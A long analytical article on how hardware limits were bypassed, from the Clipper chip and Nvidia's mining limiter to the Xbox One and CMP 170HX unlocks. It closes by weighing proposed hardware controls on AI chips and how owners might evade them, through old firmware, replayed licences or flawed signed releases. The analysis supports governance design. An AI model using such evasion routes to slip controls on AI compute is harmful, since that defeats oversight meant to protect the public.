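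Finally, NIST said the NSA had already built additional safeguards into the production cards. Denning and Smid were more cautious three months later, writing that production devices "will implement" such techniques. Blaze's timings may not hold for those cards. But if Schneier described the reset correctly, the NSA's protection added four minutes to a forgery. Denning told Markoff that she didn't think the flaw undermined Clipper. That was a reasonable view for telephones, but for email and stored files the government's answer was mostly a promise.

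### How long it took

The table counts from the White House's announcement on 16 April 1993.

| Date | Event | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 1994 | Shirriff suggests that a brute-force search could forge a LEAF | 286 days |
| 4 February 1994 | The government adopts the standard | 294 days |
| April 1994 | Blaze sends the first version of his paper to colleagues and the NSA | About 12 months |
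| 20 May 1994 | Date of the draft that NIST quoted | 399 days |
| 2 June 1994 | The *New York Times* reports the flaw | 412 days |
| 6 June 1994 | Blaze's paper becomes public | 416 days |
| November 1994 | Frankel and Yung submit an early version of their paper | About 19 months |
| 1995 | Frankel and Yung publish their attacks | At least 20 months |

The first full bypass therefore took about a year, counting to Blaze's first version, or almost fourteen months, counting to its publication. Both figures apply to messages and files on a prototype card, and neither marks the release of a tool for ordinary users. Blaze's search was too slow to help a lone caller with a standard AT&T phone.

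Counting from the announcement also makes the escrow system look more durable than it was, because outsiders had nothing convenient to test for most of that time. Blaze received a card he could program only after posting his notes of the NSA meeting in 1994, and he had written his paper by April, so he needed less than four months with the card.

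## What did the two bypasses change in practice?

Neither bypass changed much by itself. When NiceHash released its full unlock, card prices were already falling and Ethereum mining would end 131 days later. Blaze showed that people could avoid Clipper's escrow, but few people had bought Clipper devices, and no one is known to have used his forgery to defeat a wiretap. The mining limiter did have some effect on what miners would pay before it was defeated.

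### Nvidia's account and the miners' account

Nvidia told investors in May 2021 that the limiter should get more cards to gamers "at better prices" (*NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*). By early 2022, nearly every desktop card of that generation shipped with the limiter, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. But Nvidia still couldn't measure miners' share of demand, so it couldn't tell whether the limiter was working.

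NiceHash said the limiter "did not discourage miners at all". DigitalMoneyBox's *Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate Tech to Stop Crypto Miners 'Was Pointless'* (2022) repeats this from interviews by PCMag. One miner, Blake Teeter, had added limited cards to a farm that made $4,500 a month. Another, Tim Tarshis, owned 30 limited RTX 3060 cards and said the limiter hadn't made them any cheaper. Notebookcheck quotes a third, who bought limited cards because scalpers had taken everything else. These miners had already decided to buy, and NiceHash made its money from mining, so they are not a fair sample. But they show that a limited card was still worth having when nothing better was in stock.

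Sales of Nvidia's separate mining cards support the miners' account. Nvidia sold $155 million of the cards in the first quarter and forecast $400 million for the second. It sold $266 million in the second quarter and $105 million in the third, ForkLog reported. In December 2021 Kress was still predicting that large miners would turn to these cards. Revenue from the cards fell to $24 million that quarter, according to Finance Magnates' *Nvidia Financial Report Released, Strong Results, -77% in Crypto Mining Chips Revenue*.

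Meanwhile, the Ethereum network kept growing. *Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald 2021, extended in 2022 to cover the end of mining) cites a total hash rate of 643 million MH/s on 20 May 2021, two days after Nvidia announced the LHR cards. By early 2022 the total had passed 1,000 million MH/s. This growth is weaker evidence against the limiter than it looks, because the network might have grown faster without it and much of the hardware never had one. McDonald's data from mining pools and monitoring software show a wide mix of hardware in late 2021, with nearly half of the cards made by Nvidia's competitor AMD.

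Even a perfect limiter could have freed only the cards that miners were buying. The market researcher JPR estimated that miners bought about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021, a quarter of all those sold. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least 10% of all graphics processors from October 2020 to March 2022.

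### What buyers paid for limited cards

If the limiter had made no difference to miners, they would have paid as much for a limited card as for an unlimited one. The best data come from Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), which tracks average resale prices from February 2021 onward.

The first sign that the limiter affected prices came in early June 2021, just after Nvidia began adding it to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Their eBay prices were 11.5%, 8.5% and 12.6% lower than in mid-May. The price of the RTX 3090, which never had the limiter, fell by 4.4%, and that of the RTX 3060, which had been sold with one since February, fell by 3.9%. Falling mining profits can't easily explain the difference, since they should have lowered the 3090's price as well. But Nvidia was also launching two new cards that competed with these three, and many of the cards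 on eBay must still have been old stock without the limiter.

Comparing pairs of similar cards over a longer period gives clearer results. The RTX 3090 has twice the memory of the RTX 3080 Ti, which had the limiter, but is barely faster in games. The RTX 3070 Ti, which always had the limiter, is faster in games than the RTX 3070, which was sold both with and without it.

| Period | RTX 3090 (unlimited) compared with RTX 3080 Ti (limited) | RTX 3070 Ti (limited) compared with RTX 3070 (mixed) |
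|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's list prices | +25% | +20% |
| Early June 2021 | +30% | +8% |
| July 2021 | +32% | +3% |
| October 2021 | +50% | −2% |
| Late December 2021 | +45% | +5% |
| January 2022 | +37% | +9% |
| Early September 2022 | +17% | +19% |

In October 2021 buyers paid slightly less for the 3070 Ti than for the slower 3070, evidently because they were paying for mining speed. 3DTested's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), a reprint of the same index, had drawn this conclusion in July and also attributed the $600 gap between the 3090 and the 3080 Ti to mining. By September 2022, when mining was about to end, both gaps were close to the differences in list price.

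So NiceHash was wrong to say "not at all". Miners valued limited cards less, and gamers gained something from that. If the 3070 Ti had kept its usual 20% premium over the 3070 in October 2021, it would have cost about $1,370 on eBay instead of $1,124. But $1,124 was still almost twice the list price of $599.

The discount also persisted after the partial bypasses appeared. By October 2021 owners could recover about 70% of full mining speed, yet the price gap between the 3090 and the 3080 Ti was at its widest. Cryptocurrency prices were rising that autumn, so the missing 30% was worth more. Tom's Hardware's *GPU Prices Drop Along With Crypto* recorded the gap narrowing in January 2022, months before anyone released a full unlock.

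Nobody seems to have systematically tracked prices for the limited and unlimited versions of the same model. Tom's Hardware found that unlimited versions generally sold for more, but it couldn't separate the two in its data because many sellers didn't say which version they had. In 2022 a HardForum user, legcramp, saw a price difference of $100 on the 3060 Ti and none on the 3080. That is one person's reading of a few listings, but it fits the narrowing in the index.

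### How much mining the limiter prevented

Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, in a change called the Merge. Since then, people who deposit coins as security have approved new blocks, so the network no longer needs the guessing that graphics cards did. The Merge came 485 days after the LHR announcement. The table groups those days by the best speed that public software gave a diligent RTX 3080 Ti owner.

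| Best public method | Share of full speed | Days | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 89 | 18% |
| NBMiner's first partial bypass | 67% | 53 | 11% |
| T-Rex's partial bypass | 73% | 212 | 44% |
| Full unlock | 100% | 131 | 27% |

A well-informed owner could use an average of about 76% of the card's mining capacity over the rest of Ethereum mining. The limiter blocked the other 24%, a little more than half of the 45% it would have blocked if nobody had found a bypass. The share of income lost was probably larger, since the 131 unrestricted days came when mining paid poorly. Owners who were slower to update lost more.

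The full unlock came too late to add much to miners' earnings. Tom's Hardware estimated that a 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day in May 2022, the same as in February. At that rate, the full unlock would have added about $124 per card by the Merge, before subtracting the cost of any extra electricity. A miner buying a new card would have needed almost a year to recover its price. Tom's Hardware therefore doubted that the unlock would set off another rush for cards, and no rush followed. McDonald estimated that the network's power use peaked on 13 May 2022, six days after NiceHash's announcement. By early September, the network's hash rate was almost a fifth below its record.

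Prices fell too, even though the limiter no longer worked. Between January and early September 2022, the average eBay price of a 3080 Ti fell 59%, from $1,864 to $766, and that of a 3090 fell 65%. TechPowerUp credited the cryptocurrency crash and the Merge, rather than the limiter, with bringing prices down to a level gamers could accept, and the timing supports this.

After the Merge, many miners switched to other coins. Kiffer and colleagues found that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power moved to other networks at the peak, and at least 12% was still there more than five months later. But income per unit of mining power fell by 87.7%. Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* estimated that about 20 million graphics processors had been mining Ethereum and that most could now earn less than 50 cents a day. At that rate, a used 3080 Ti would take more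 than four years to pay for itself.

The limiter therefore partly worked. It made most new cards less attractive to miners for about a year, nearly three-quarters of the time in which the restriction could matter. It did not end the shortage, and Nvidia could not have known that the Merge would come so soon after the unlock.

### Who bought Clipper

The government was Clipper's main customer from the start. In February 1993, the FBI's director sent the White House a briefing on a plan to buy 9,000 of AT&T's telephone devices for about $9 million (Sessions, 1993). The leading funding option was assets the Justice Department had seized. The devices would cost half as much as the secure phones the FBI was already using.

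AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 devices in the series by early 1996, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). These included four models, two of which had no Clipper chip. Government customers were the main buyers of the Clipper-only model. If the FBI bought as many devices as it planned to, private buyers took at most about 6,000 of all kinds. Blaze writes in a photo caption, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, that most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for over ten years.

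The PCMCIA card that Blaze had used did better. In 1995, a year after newspapers reported the flaw, the NSA invited bids for 750,000 of these cards, by then called Fortezza, for a Defense Department messaging system. The flaw evidently didn't worry the department, which wanted to keep outsiders from reading its messages.

### Would Clipper have failed anyway?

Accounts disagree about how much Blaze's paper contributed to Clipper's end. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls it the "final death blow". In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze thinks he may have hastened the end, but that a sounder escrow mechanism would not have saved the scheme. He gives two main reasons. First, a growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for thieves. Second, by the 1990s software could encrypt at almost no extra cost, whereas Clipper required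 a special chip. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* lists the price of a programmed chip as $26, not including the rest of the device.

Blaze's view is more convincing, partly because he had the most to gain from the other one. Kehl and colleagues also collected evidence that people opposed the chip before they knew about the forgery. Only two of the 320 public comments that NIST received in 1993 were favourable. In a poll in March 1994, two months before the draft reached the press, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. A trade association that included AT&T had also criticised the plan, even though AT&T was building the first product.

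The Clipper flaw still did some political damage, which did not depend on anyone using it to evade a wiretap. Cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *A history of backdoors* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015) that a fundamental error in an expensive NSA design was "a big deal" even if it only let users misuse the device. The error gave opponents a reason to doubt that the government was competent to set technical standards for everyone else.

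The government kept pursuing key escrow well after it gave up on the Clipper chip. In 1995 it offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys, instead of the usual 40, if an approved third party held copies of the keys. Under the draft rules, the software had to resist anything that could disable its escrow feature, and it could not communicate with products whose escrow feature had been disabled. Companies also disliked this proposal and the one that followed. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it.

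The government also gradually gave up export controls, its main means of persuasion. A 1996 order moved most commercial encryption off the list of munitions, and in September 1999 the White House lifted almost all restrictions on retail products. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad. That explanation fits the sequence of concessions better than any technical one.

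By then the limit built into the chip had lost its purpose, because Skipjack's publication in June 1998 had let anyone use the cipher without a LEAF. At first, encryption did little to hinder investigators. Blaze cites the official wiretap report for 2010, which shows that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and that it never kept them from the evidence. Those figures predate the strong default encryption that phone makers introduced a few years later.

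### A bypass people used and one they didn't need

No use of the forgery outside the laboratory appears in Blaze's retrospective, written 17 years after his paper, or in the other histories. That is weak evidence that nobody used it, because investigators would notice a forged LEAF only if they tapped the line and tried to decrypt the call, and they might not announce it. The sales figures are stronger evidence, since hardly any private citizens owned the equipment. Free software such as PGP, an email encryption program, was also easier to use than a forgery.

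Miners had no such substitute. They wanted their limited cards to mine faster, and cards without the limiter were scarce and expensive. Each extra MH/s earned money every day, so ordinary owners had good reason to install each new bypass, though nobody has published a count of how many did.

Clipper might have followed the same course if the government had outlawed the alternatives. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* describes internal documents in which the FBI concluded that this type of encryption would have to be mandatory. Under such a law, people who wanted private conversations would have had to use escrowed devices, and many of them would have wanted a program that forged LEAFs. Instead, buyers rejected Clipper before many owners had a reason to attack it.

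## Which hardware limits have lasted longer?

People remember the mining limiter and the Clipper chip because they failed, so the two cases can't show how often hardware limits fail. If makers had shipped fifty such limits and five had failed, the histories would mostly be about those five. Including longer-lived limits helps but adds another bias, because some of them became famous for lasting so long. Limits that nobody attacked leave no record, and neither do secret bypasses.

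A few hand-picked cases can show what is possible, and a single counterexample can refute a rule such as "hardware locks are always broken within a year". But the cases can't establish how likely the next limit is to last five years.

### Nvidia's firmware signature check

Around 2010, scammers loaded the wrong firmware onto graphics cards to pass them off as other models. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* says Nvidia responded by making its cards check the firmware's signature, starting with the GeForce 900 series in 2014. Most of the fakes disappeared. The check also stopped overclockers from editing the firmware, which controls a card's power and cooling, and it badly held back the free Linux driver for newer cards.

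In 2023, about nine years later, two free tools let owners load almost any firmware onto almost any GeForce card. On the RTX 20 series and some older cards, owners could load firmware they had edited themselves, but on the RTX 30 and 40 series they could only load official firmware made for a different card. Some owners had already loaded another card's official firmware onto these newer cards by 2021.

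Miners had removed the mining limiter from RTX 30 cards a year earlier without defeating the signature check meant to help protect it. A security measure can last a long time simply because attackers have found a way around it.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 and ran only officially signed games, according to Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked*. Its designers expected attackers to break parts of it. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, explains that Microsoft signed each layer of the system separately and tied it to keys that changed over time, so breaking one version didn't let an attacker run or decrypt later updates and games. In 2024 a researcher released an exploit for the part of the system that runs apps, but it didn't unlock games, and Microsoft patched the flaw.

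The boot ROM, the first code to run when the console starts, was the one piece of code outside this scheme. It is part of the chip, and Microsoft can't change it after manufacture. In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that two precisely timed voltage disturbances could defeat it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the search for the right timing at between 100,000 and several million restarts. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever* reports that the break lets an owner run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware.

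The Xbox One went more than twelve years without a full public break. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that Microsoft can't patch the method, but that it works only on the original model and is impractical for widespread use.

### The cuts to Nvidia's mining cards

The CMP 170HX was the top model in the line of mining cards that Nvidia sold alongside its gaming cards with the mining limiter. It launched on 1 September 2021, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB*, and uses the same chip as the A100, an expensive data-centre card for AI. Nvidia kept the fast memory access that mining needs and cut most of the chip's other capabilities. Ernicke reports in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the 8-gigabyte version physically has 80 gigabytes of memory, and that only 70 of the chip's 128 processor blocks are active, compared with 108 on an A100.

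Nvidia also slowed one very common instruction, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS* gives its speed as 0.39 trillion operations per second, about 2% of an A100's. Programs that avoided the instruction could reach 6.25 trillion, 16 times as much. Avoiding it was a useful partial bypass after Ethereum mining ended, but it required rewriting or recompiling software and did not restore the missing memory.

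The larger bypasses came in 2026. According to the hardware site KOCPC, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a paper in June on a flaw in Falcon, the security processor in Nvidia's chips, and used the flaw to remove restrictions on the card by software alone. KOCPC overstated the result by saying he had removed all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported in August that a free tool raised the usable memory from 8 to 64 gigabytes, and from 10 to 40 on the card's other version.

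On 10 November an engineer who goes by Kate published a way to recover the rest. She disturbed the chip's voltage so that the part that controls its fuses allowed changes it normally blocks. Nine of her ten cards then had 80 gigabytes of usable memory, and the tenth had 64. *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026) adds that unlocked cards can have 120 to 126 working processor blocks, more than a normal A100. Nvidia may have disabled some parts because they were faulty, so ten cards are too few to show how many others would do as well.

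The software bypass thus arrived a little under five years after launch, and the fuller one after just over five.

### Circuits that aren't there

Scientific programs often use double-precision numbers, which take 64 bits each instead of the usual 32. Gaming cards handle these very slowly. In the main gaming chip of the RTX 30 series, Nvidia built 128 single-precision units into each processor block but only two double-precision units, so double precision runs at 1/64 the speed of single precision. According to Nvidia's description of the chip, those two units were included so that programs needing double precision would still run correctly. The A100's chip has one double-precision unit for every two single-precision ones.

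No public tool has unlocked the missing double-precision speed, because the chips lack the extra circuits it would require. But programmers can partly work around the gap. In 2023 Hiroyuki Ootomo, Katsuhisa Ozaki and Rio Yokota showed how to multiply matrices to double-precision accuracy on circuits meant for small whole numbers, and on gaming cards this was faster than using the double-precision units. The method helps only with matrix multiplication, but that makes up a lot of scientific computing.

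Nvidia took a different approach to an operation common in AI training, multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding up the results in 32 bits. GeForce cards had the circuits to do this at full speed, but Nvidia limited them to half speed and said so in its specifications. Workstation cards with the same chips ran at full speed. In October 2026, several free programs removed the limit on the RTX 20, 30 and 40 series. TechSpot's *Modders unlock hidden AI power on Nvidia RTX 20-, 30-, and 40-series* (2026) reports that an RTX 3090 Ti went from 87.5 to 157.4 trillion operations per second in one matrix test. An RTX 4090's peak rate doubled, but real matrix work on it gained only 12 to 34%. Owners didn't need to replace the firmware, so they again bypassed the signature check.

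The table lists the first public bypass of each limit. "Full" means owners recovered all or nearly all of what the limit withheld, on at least some models.

| Limit | On sale | First partial bypass | First full bypass | How a bypass spreads | Maker's ability to repair devices already sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce firmware signature check | 2014 | By 2021, official firmware from other cards | 2023, RTX 20 series and some older cards | As software | Weak, since owners can refuse updates |
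| Xbox One boot security | November 2013 | 2024, apps only | March 2026, original model | Work on each console | Good for the software, none for the boot ROM |
| Computing cuts on the CMP 170HX | September 2021 | After mining ended in 2022, by avoiding one instruction | November 2026, most cards tested | Mostly as software; the rest needs work on each card | Weak against software, none against the hardware method |
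| Half-speed AI arithmetic on GeForce cards | 2018, RTX 20 series | None known before the full bypass | October 2026 | As software | Weak, since owners can keep old drivers |
| Low double-precision speed | 2020, RTX 30 series | 2023, matrix multiplication only | None | The workaround spreads as software | No flaw to repair |

### Software bypasses and work on each device

A software bypass takes almost no effort to copy. Once someone had written the unlocker for the CMP 170HX, other owners only had to install it and could undo it later. Kate's method requires soldering, and Ernicke says it takes one to 48 hours of repeated attempts per card. The changes are permanent, and a mistake can ruin the card.

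The hardware method added less than the effort might suggest, because the software tool had already recovered 64 of the card's 80 gigabytes of memory. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in one test of half-precision arithmetic, the card reached 50.1 trillion operations per second with the software unlock and 85.9 with the hardware modification, compared with 72.5 for an A100. The software method, which spread easily, therefore gave owners 80% of the memory and, in that test, 58% of the hardware-modified card's speed.

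Having to work on each device is also a much bigger obstacle for a hobbyist than for an organisation. Leong puts the parts for Kate's circuit board at $8 to $10. If a card takes 24 hours on average, one board would need 27 years to get through 10,000 cards. A well-staffed owner could run a thousand boards in parallel and finish in ten days. The parts would cost about $10,000, and the owner would also have to pay for soldering and would lose some cards.

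The skill needed to defeat a limit can also fall quickly. Popular AI describes a hobbyist who reported reaching 80 gigabytes on 15 November, five days after Kate published. The hobbyist reported nearly 15 hours of work, with help from AI coding tools. Other owners succeeded later that month, and some failed while making the permanent changes.

### Why some limits lasted longer

How deeply a limit is built into the device is a better guide to how a bypass will spread than to when someone will find it. Deeper limits have often lasted longer. Missing circuits have lasted best, the Xbox's boot ROM took twelve years to break, and the mining limiter, which depended on the driver, was defeated in about fourteen months. But the half-speed limit lasted eight years on the RTX 20 series, even though a small program could remove it. That is longer than the cuts on the CMP 170HX lasted, although those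 relied partly on fuses.

The value of a bypass explains fairly well when the mining card was unlocked. While Ethereum mining paid, the card's owners had little use for general computing. By August 2026, memory was scarce, many people wanted to run AI models at home, and a used CMP 170HX cost about $250. After the unlock, some sellers asked $1,200 to $2,000, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*. One user on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, ran a model with 744 billion parameters on eight unlocked cards.

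The half-speed limit probably benefited from the same lack of interest, since few people trained AI models at home in 2018. Both limits were therefore weaker than their long survival suggests, because for much of that time hardly anyone had a good reason to attack them. But the value of breaking a limit can't fully explain how long it lasts. Pirated games are worth a good deal to console owners, yet the Xbox One's protections lasted longer than any of the locks on graphics cards.

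Perhaps fewer skilled people attacked the Xbox. From 2016 Microsoft let any owner pay a small fee to switch a console into a developer mode and run their own programs, so hobbyists who didn't care about piracy had less reason to break it. This explanation is plausible but hard to test because nobody counts failed attempts, though TweakTown mentions many over the decade.

A clearer difference is what owners lose by keeping old software. An Xbox owner who refuses updates loses new games and online play, while a miner who refused a new driver lost almost nothing. Nvidia can still break a bypass with an update. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest driver update breaks mVolt+ overclocking functionality* reports that it did so in August 2026 to an app that raised the power limit of RTX 50 cards. But an update like that mostly affects people who want something else from the new driver. What Xbox owners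 lose by refusing updates helps explain why software attacks on the console achieved so little. It doesn't explain why the boot ROM survived, since Microsoft had no way to update it and had to get it right the first time.

The companies' incentives also differed. Piracy would have cost Microsoft and its game publishers sales throughout the console's life, whereas Nvidia had already been paid for a limited card when a miner unlocked it. But a financial incentive doesn't guarantee a strong lock. Nvidia's half-speed limit gave AI developers a reason to buy its workstation cards, yet Nvidia still left the limit where software could remove it.

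The Xbox had nearly all of these advantages. Microsoft had a lot to lose, so it paid for protection deep in the chip, and it kept selling games that required new software. Because the comparison includes only one such console, we can't tell how long its protection would have lasted with just one or two of these advantages.

### Who was attacking

In 1996 Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn published *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note*, a survey of attacks on smartcards and other supposedly secure chips. They used a classification from IBM that sorts attackers by their means:

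- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but know little about the system and have modest equipment. They usually exploit a weakness that already exists.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training and experience, and often sophisticated tools. They needn't work for the maker.
- Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of specialists, pay for the most advanced equipment and design new attacks.

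Anderson and Kuhn warned that chip makers were overconfident. The chips they broke included a processor that a government signals agency had called the most secure generally available. They also described attacks that briefly disturb a processor's power or clock, the general method that defeated the Xbox One and the CMP 170HX thirty years later.

The people who publicly broke the limits in the table fit the first two classes. Kate published on a personal blog, Pry worked at a university, and Gaasedelen is a specialist who presented his work at a conference. None is known to have been backed by a government laboratory. The Xbox One's twelve years therefore show how long it withstood individuals and small groups, some of them very skilled. A funded organisation that started at the same time might have broken it much sooner.

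AI tools are also making the classes less distinct. WinFuture's *Nachgebauter Nvidia-Treiber umgeht GPU-Sperren, steigert Performance* (2026) describes Nvdriver, a free replacement for Nvidia's Linux driver that appeared in late November. Its developer used AI to reverse-engineer Nvidia's software and wants to remove the software locks on every generation of cards since 2014. The project is at an early stage and has been tested on physical cards from only one generation so far. If it succeeds, owners will no longer need to find an old driver with a flaw, because they will have one that doesn't enforce the limits.

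## Would proposed limits on AI chips share these weaknesses?

Some proposed limits would share these weaknesses. Most would not depend on guessing what a chip is doing, which was Nvidia's hardest problem. But the designs that could be ready soonest rely on firmware that a single company signs, so one bad release or stolen key could defeat them.

### The proposals

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version of offline licensing that a maker could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own number and permits a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip then does the following:

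1. It looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. It records the number as used and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence permits 10^15 cycles. On a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, that would last nearly eight days.

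In 2025 Petrie moved the check from firmware into circuits. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling an essential operation such as adding numbers or routing data. Each block has its own meter, which starts at zero when the power comes on. To refill it, the block generates a random 128-bit number, and the authorising body returns a signed licence valid only for that number. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

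*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip's work and checks it against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The rules can change later if enough members of a named group approve. In the most robust version, the guarantee processor sits on the data path to and from the AI chip, possibly in place of the network card.

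*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) presents circuits that slow a chip by degrees while it runs, mainly by restricting its fast on-chip memory. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting one such resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%.

Two other proposals don't depend on trusting the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a chip puzzles and timing the answers to estimate how busy it is. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's network cables and later rerunning random samples of the work.

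| Weakness of the older limits | Designs that repeat it | Designs that avoid or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the workload | Throttling with an automatic trigger; flexHEG if it scans undeclared work | Both forms of licensing; checks outside the chip |
| Old software that keeps working | Firmware licensing, on chips that never received the update | Firmware licensing on updated chips; off-switches; checks outside the chip |
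| The maker's own signed mistakes | Firmware licensing | FlexHEG, through outside review; checks outside the chip |
| A check that can't verify what matters | Timed puzzles; both forms of licensing, in part | FlexHEG; checks outside the chip |
| Unlimited cheap attempts | Firmware licensing, against physical attacks | Off-switches; flexHEG with an enclosure that disables the chip |
| Stolen code or keys | Firmware licensing | Off-switches, in part; checks outside the chip |

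### Guessing the workload

Forbidden AI work would be harder to detect than the mining Nvidia tried to limit. Ethereum accepted only the exact Ethash calculation, so miners could change little about it except its pace. AI developers can train a model in different ways. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of the arithmetic in language models. A chip could probably recognise matrix multiplication, but that by itself would not distinguish training a forbidden model from running a permitted one, because both consist largely of it.

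Offline licensing avoids the problem by counting cycles regardless of what the chip is doing, which is why Petrie expected it to be simpler to build than Nvidia's mining limits. But a licence permits any use. A weather service and a secret training project would use up their licences at the same rate, so the regulator has to find out in some other way what the owner is doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest issuing the next licence only after auditors have seen evidence that the owner's past work followed the rules.

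FlexHEG is meant to enforce rules about what chips compute, such as a cap on the total arithmetic in a training run that uses many chips. One option is to scan ordinary programs automatically, which is closest to what Nvidia tried. Another is to have developers declare the structure of their calculation and then check the declaration. This second option gives developers a reason to make their work easy to recognise, whereas miners had a strong reason to disguise theirs.

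Throttling depends on its trigger, which Ma and Forzani deliberately leave to others. They mention classifying a model's behaviour on the chip, which would bring back Nvidia's problem in a harder form. They also mention a signed command from a trusted authority, which would avoid that problem, but an owner could try to block the command. Licensing doesn't have this drawback, because the chip stops if no licence arrives.

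An authority could use the throttle to slow one kind of work more than another, without any detector. Shrinking the chip's shared cache slowed the processing of a prompt by up to 80% but hardly affected the writing of the answer. Adding delay to the same cache slowed writing the answer more than processing the prompt. Either change might also slow other programs that rely on the cache.

### Old software that keeps working

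Nvidia repaired its limiter in May 2022, but miners kept their old drivers. Petrie's licensing design relies on rollback protection to prevent this. The chip stores a minimum version number, or ratchet, that can only go up. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists rollback protection, so the H100 probably already has the necessary parts. Petrie adds that someone should confirm the ratchet has moved, ideally through remote attestation.

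The owner still has to install the update that raises the ratchet. A regulator would have leverage that Nvidia lacked, because it could refuse new licences to any chip that had not reported the new version. But this wouldn't work on an owner who was already using the flaw to skip the licence check and so no longer needed licences.

Chips sold before licensing began are a bigger gap. Petrie suggests that governments could compel their owners to update, or make the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. Such conditions might persuade a cloud company that plans to keep buying, but they would have much less influence on a state that has decided to leave an agreement.

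Old licences, like old software, can be useful to an owner. If the owner could restore the chip's memory to an earlier state, the chip would have no record of using a licence and would accept it again. Petrie's more secure option is to record each licence in eFuses, which nobody can reset, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. An owner who stopped receiving licences could then keep using the chip for up to 18 days, or longer with a stockpile of unused licences.

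The embedded off-switches avoid both problems because each licence answers a random number that the block has just generated. Suppose a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day. After five years there would be about 3.7 trillion old licences, and the chance that a new number matched any of them would be about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie gives 1 in 10^25, after a slip in the multiplication that makes no practical difference.)

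### The maker's own signed mistakes

Rollback protection doesn't help if the newest firmware has the flaw. As Petrie acknowledges, an owner could load a flawed release onto any chip last updated before that release and exploit the flaw indefinitely. Petrie proposes testing every release thoroughly and, if a flaw gets through, fixing it and raising the ratchet. This is sensible, but Nvidia also had good reason to test its drivers and still published one without the full limit.

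The mistake doesn't have to be in the licensing code, either. Owners unlocked Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card through a flaw in its general security processor. Petrie wanted researchers with no ties to the chip makers to attack the licensing design before anyone used it, because the makers might prioritize keeping costs low and not disturbing customers.

Putting the check into fixed circuits removes the risk of a bad update but makes every mistake permanent. A faulty block could also stop a chip whose owner had a valid licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends putting several different block designs on each chip, so that one flaw wouldn't unlock all of it. The designs have to differ because 10,000 copies of a flawed circuit all have the same flaw. Someone would also have to inspect the layout to check that no useful route through the chip avoids the blocks.

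Petrie and Aarne would publish the design of the guarantee processor so that outsiders could look for mistakes. They expect this to be easier with a purpose-built processor than with firmware on a proprietary chip. Their rule that several parties must approve each update would make it harder for any one party to weaken the limit quietly, but it could also delay an urgent repair if the parties distrusted each other.

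### A check that can't verify what matters

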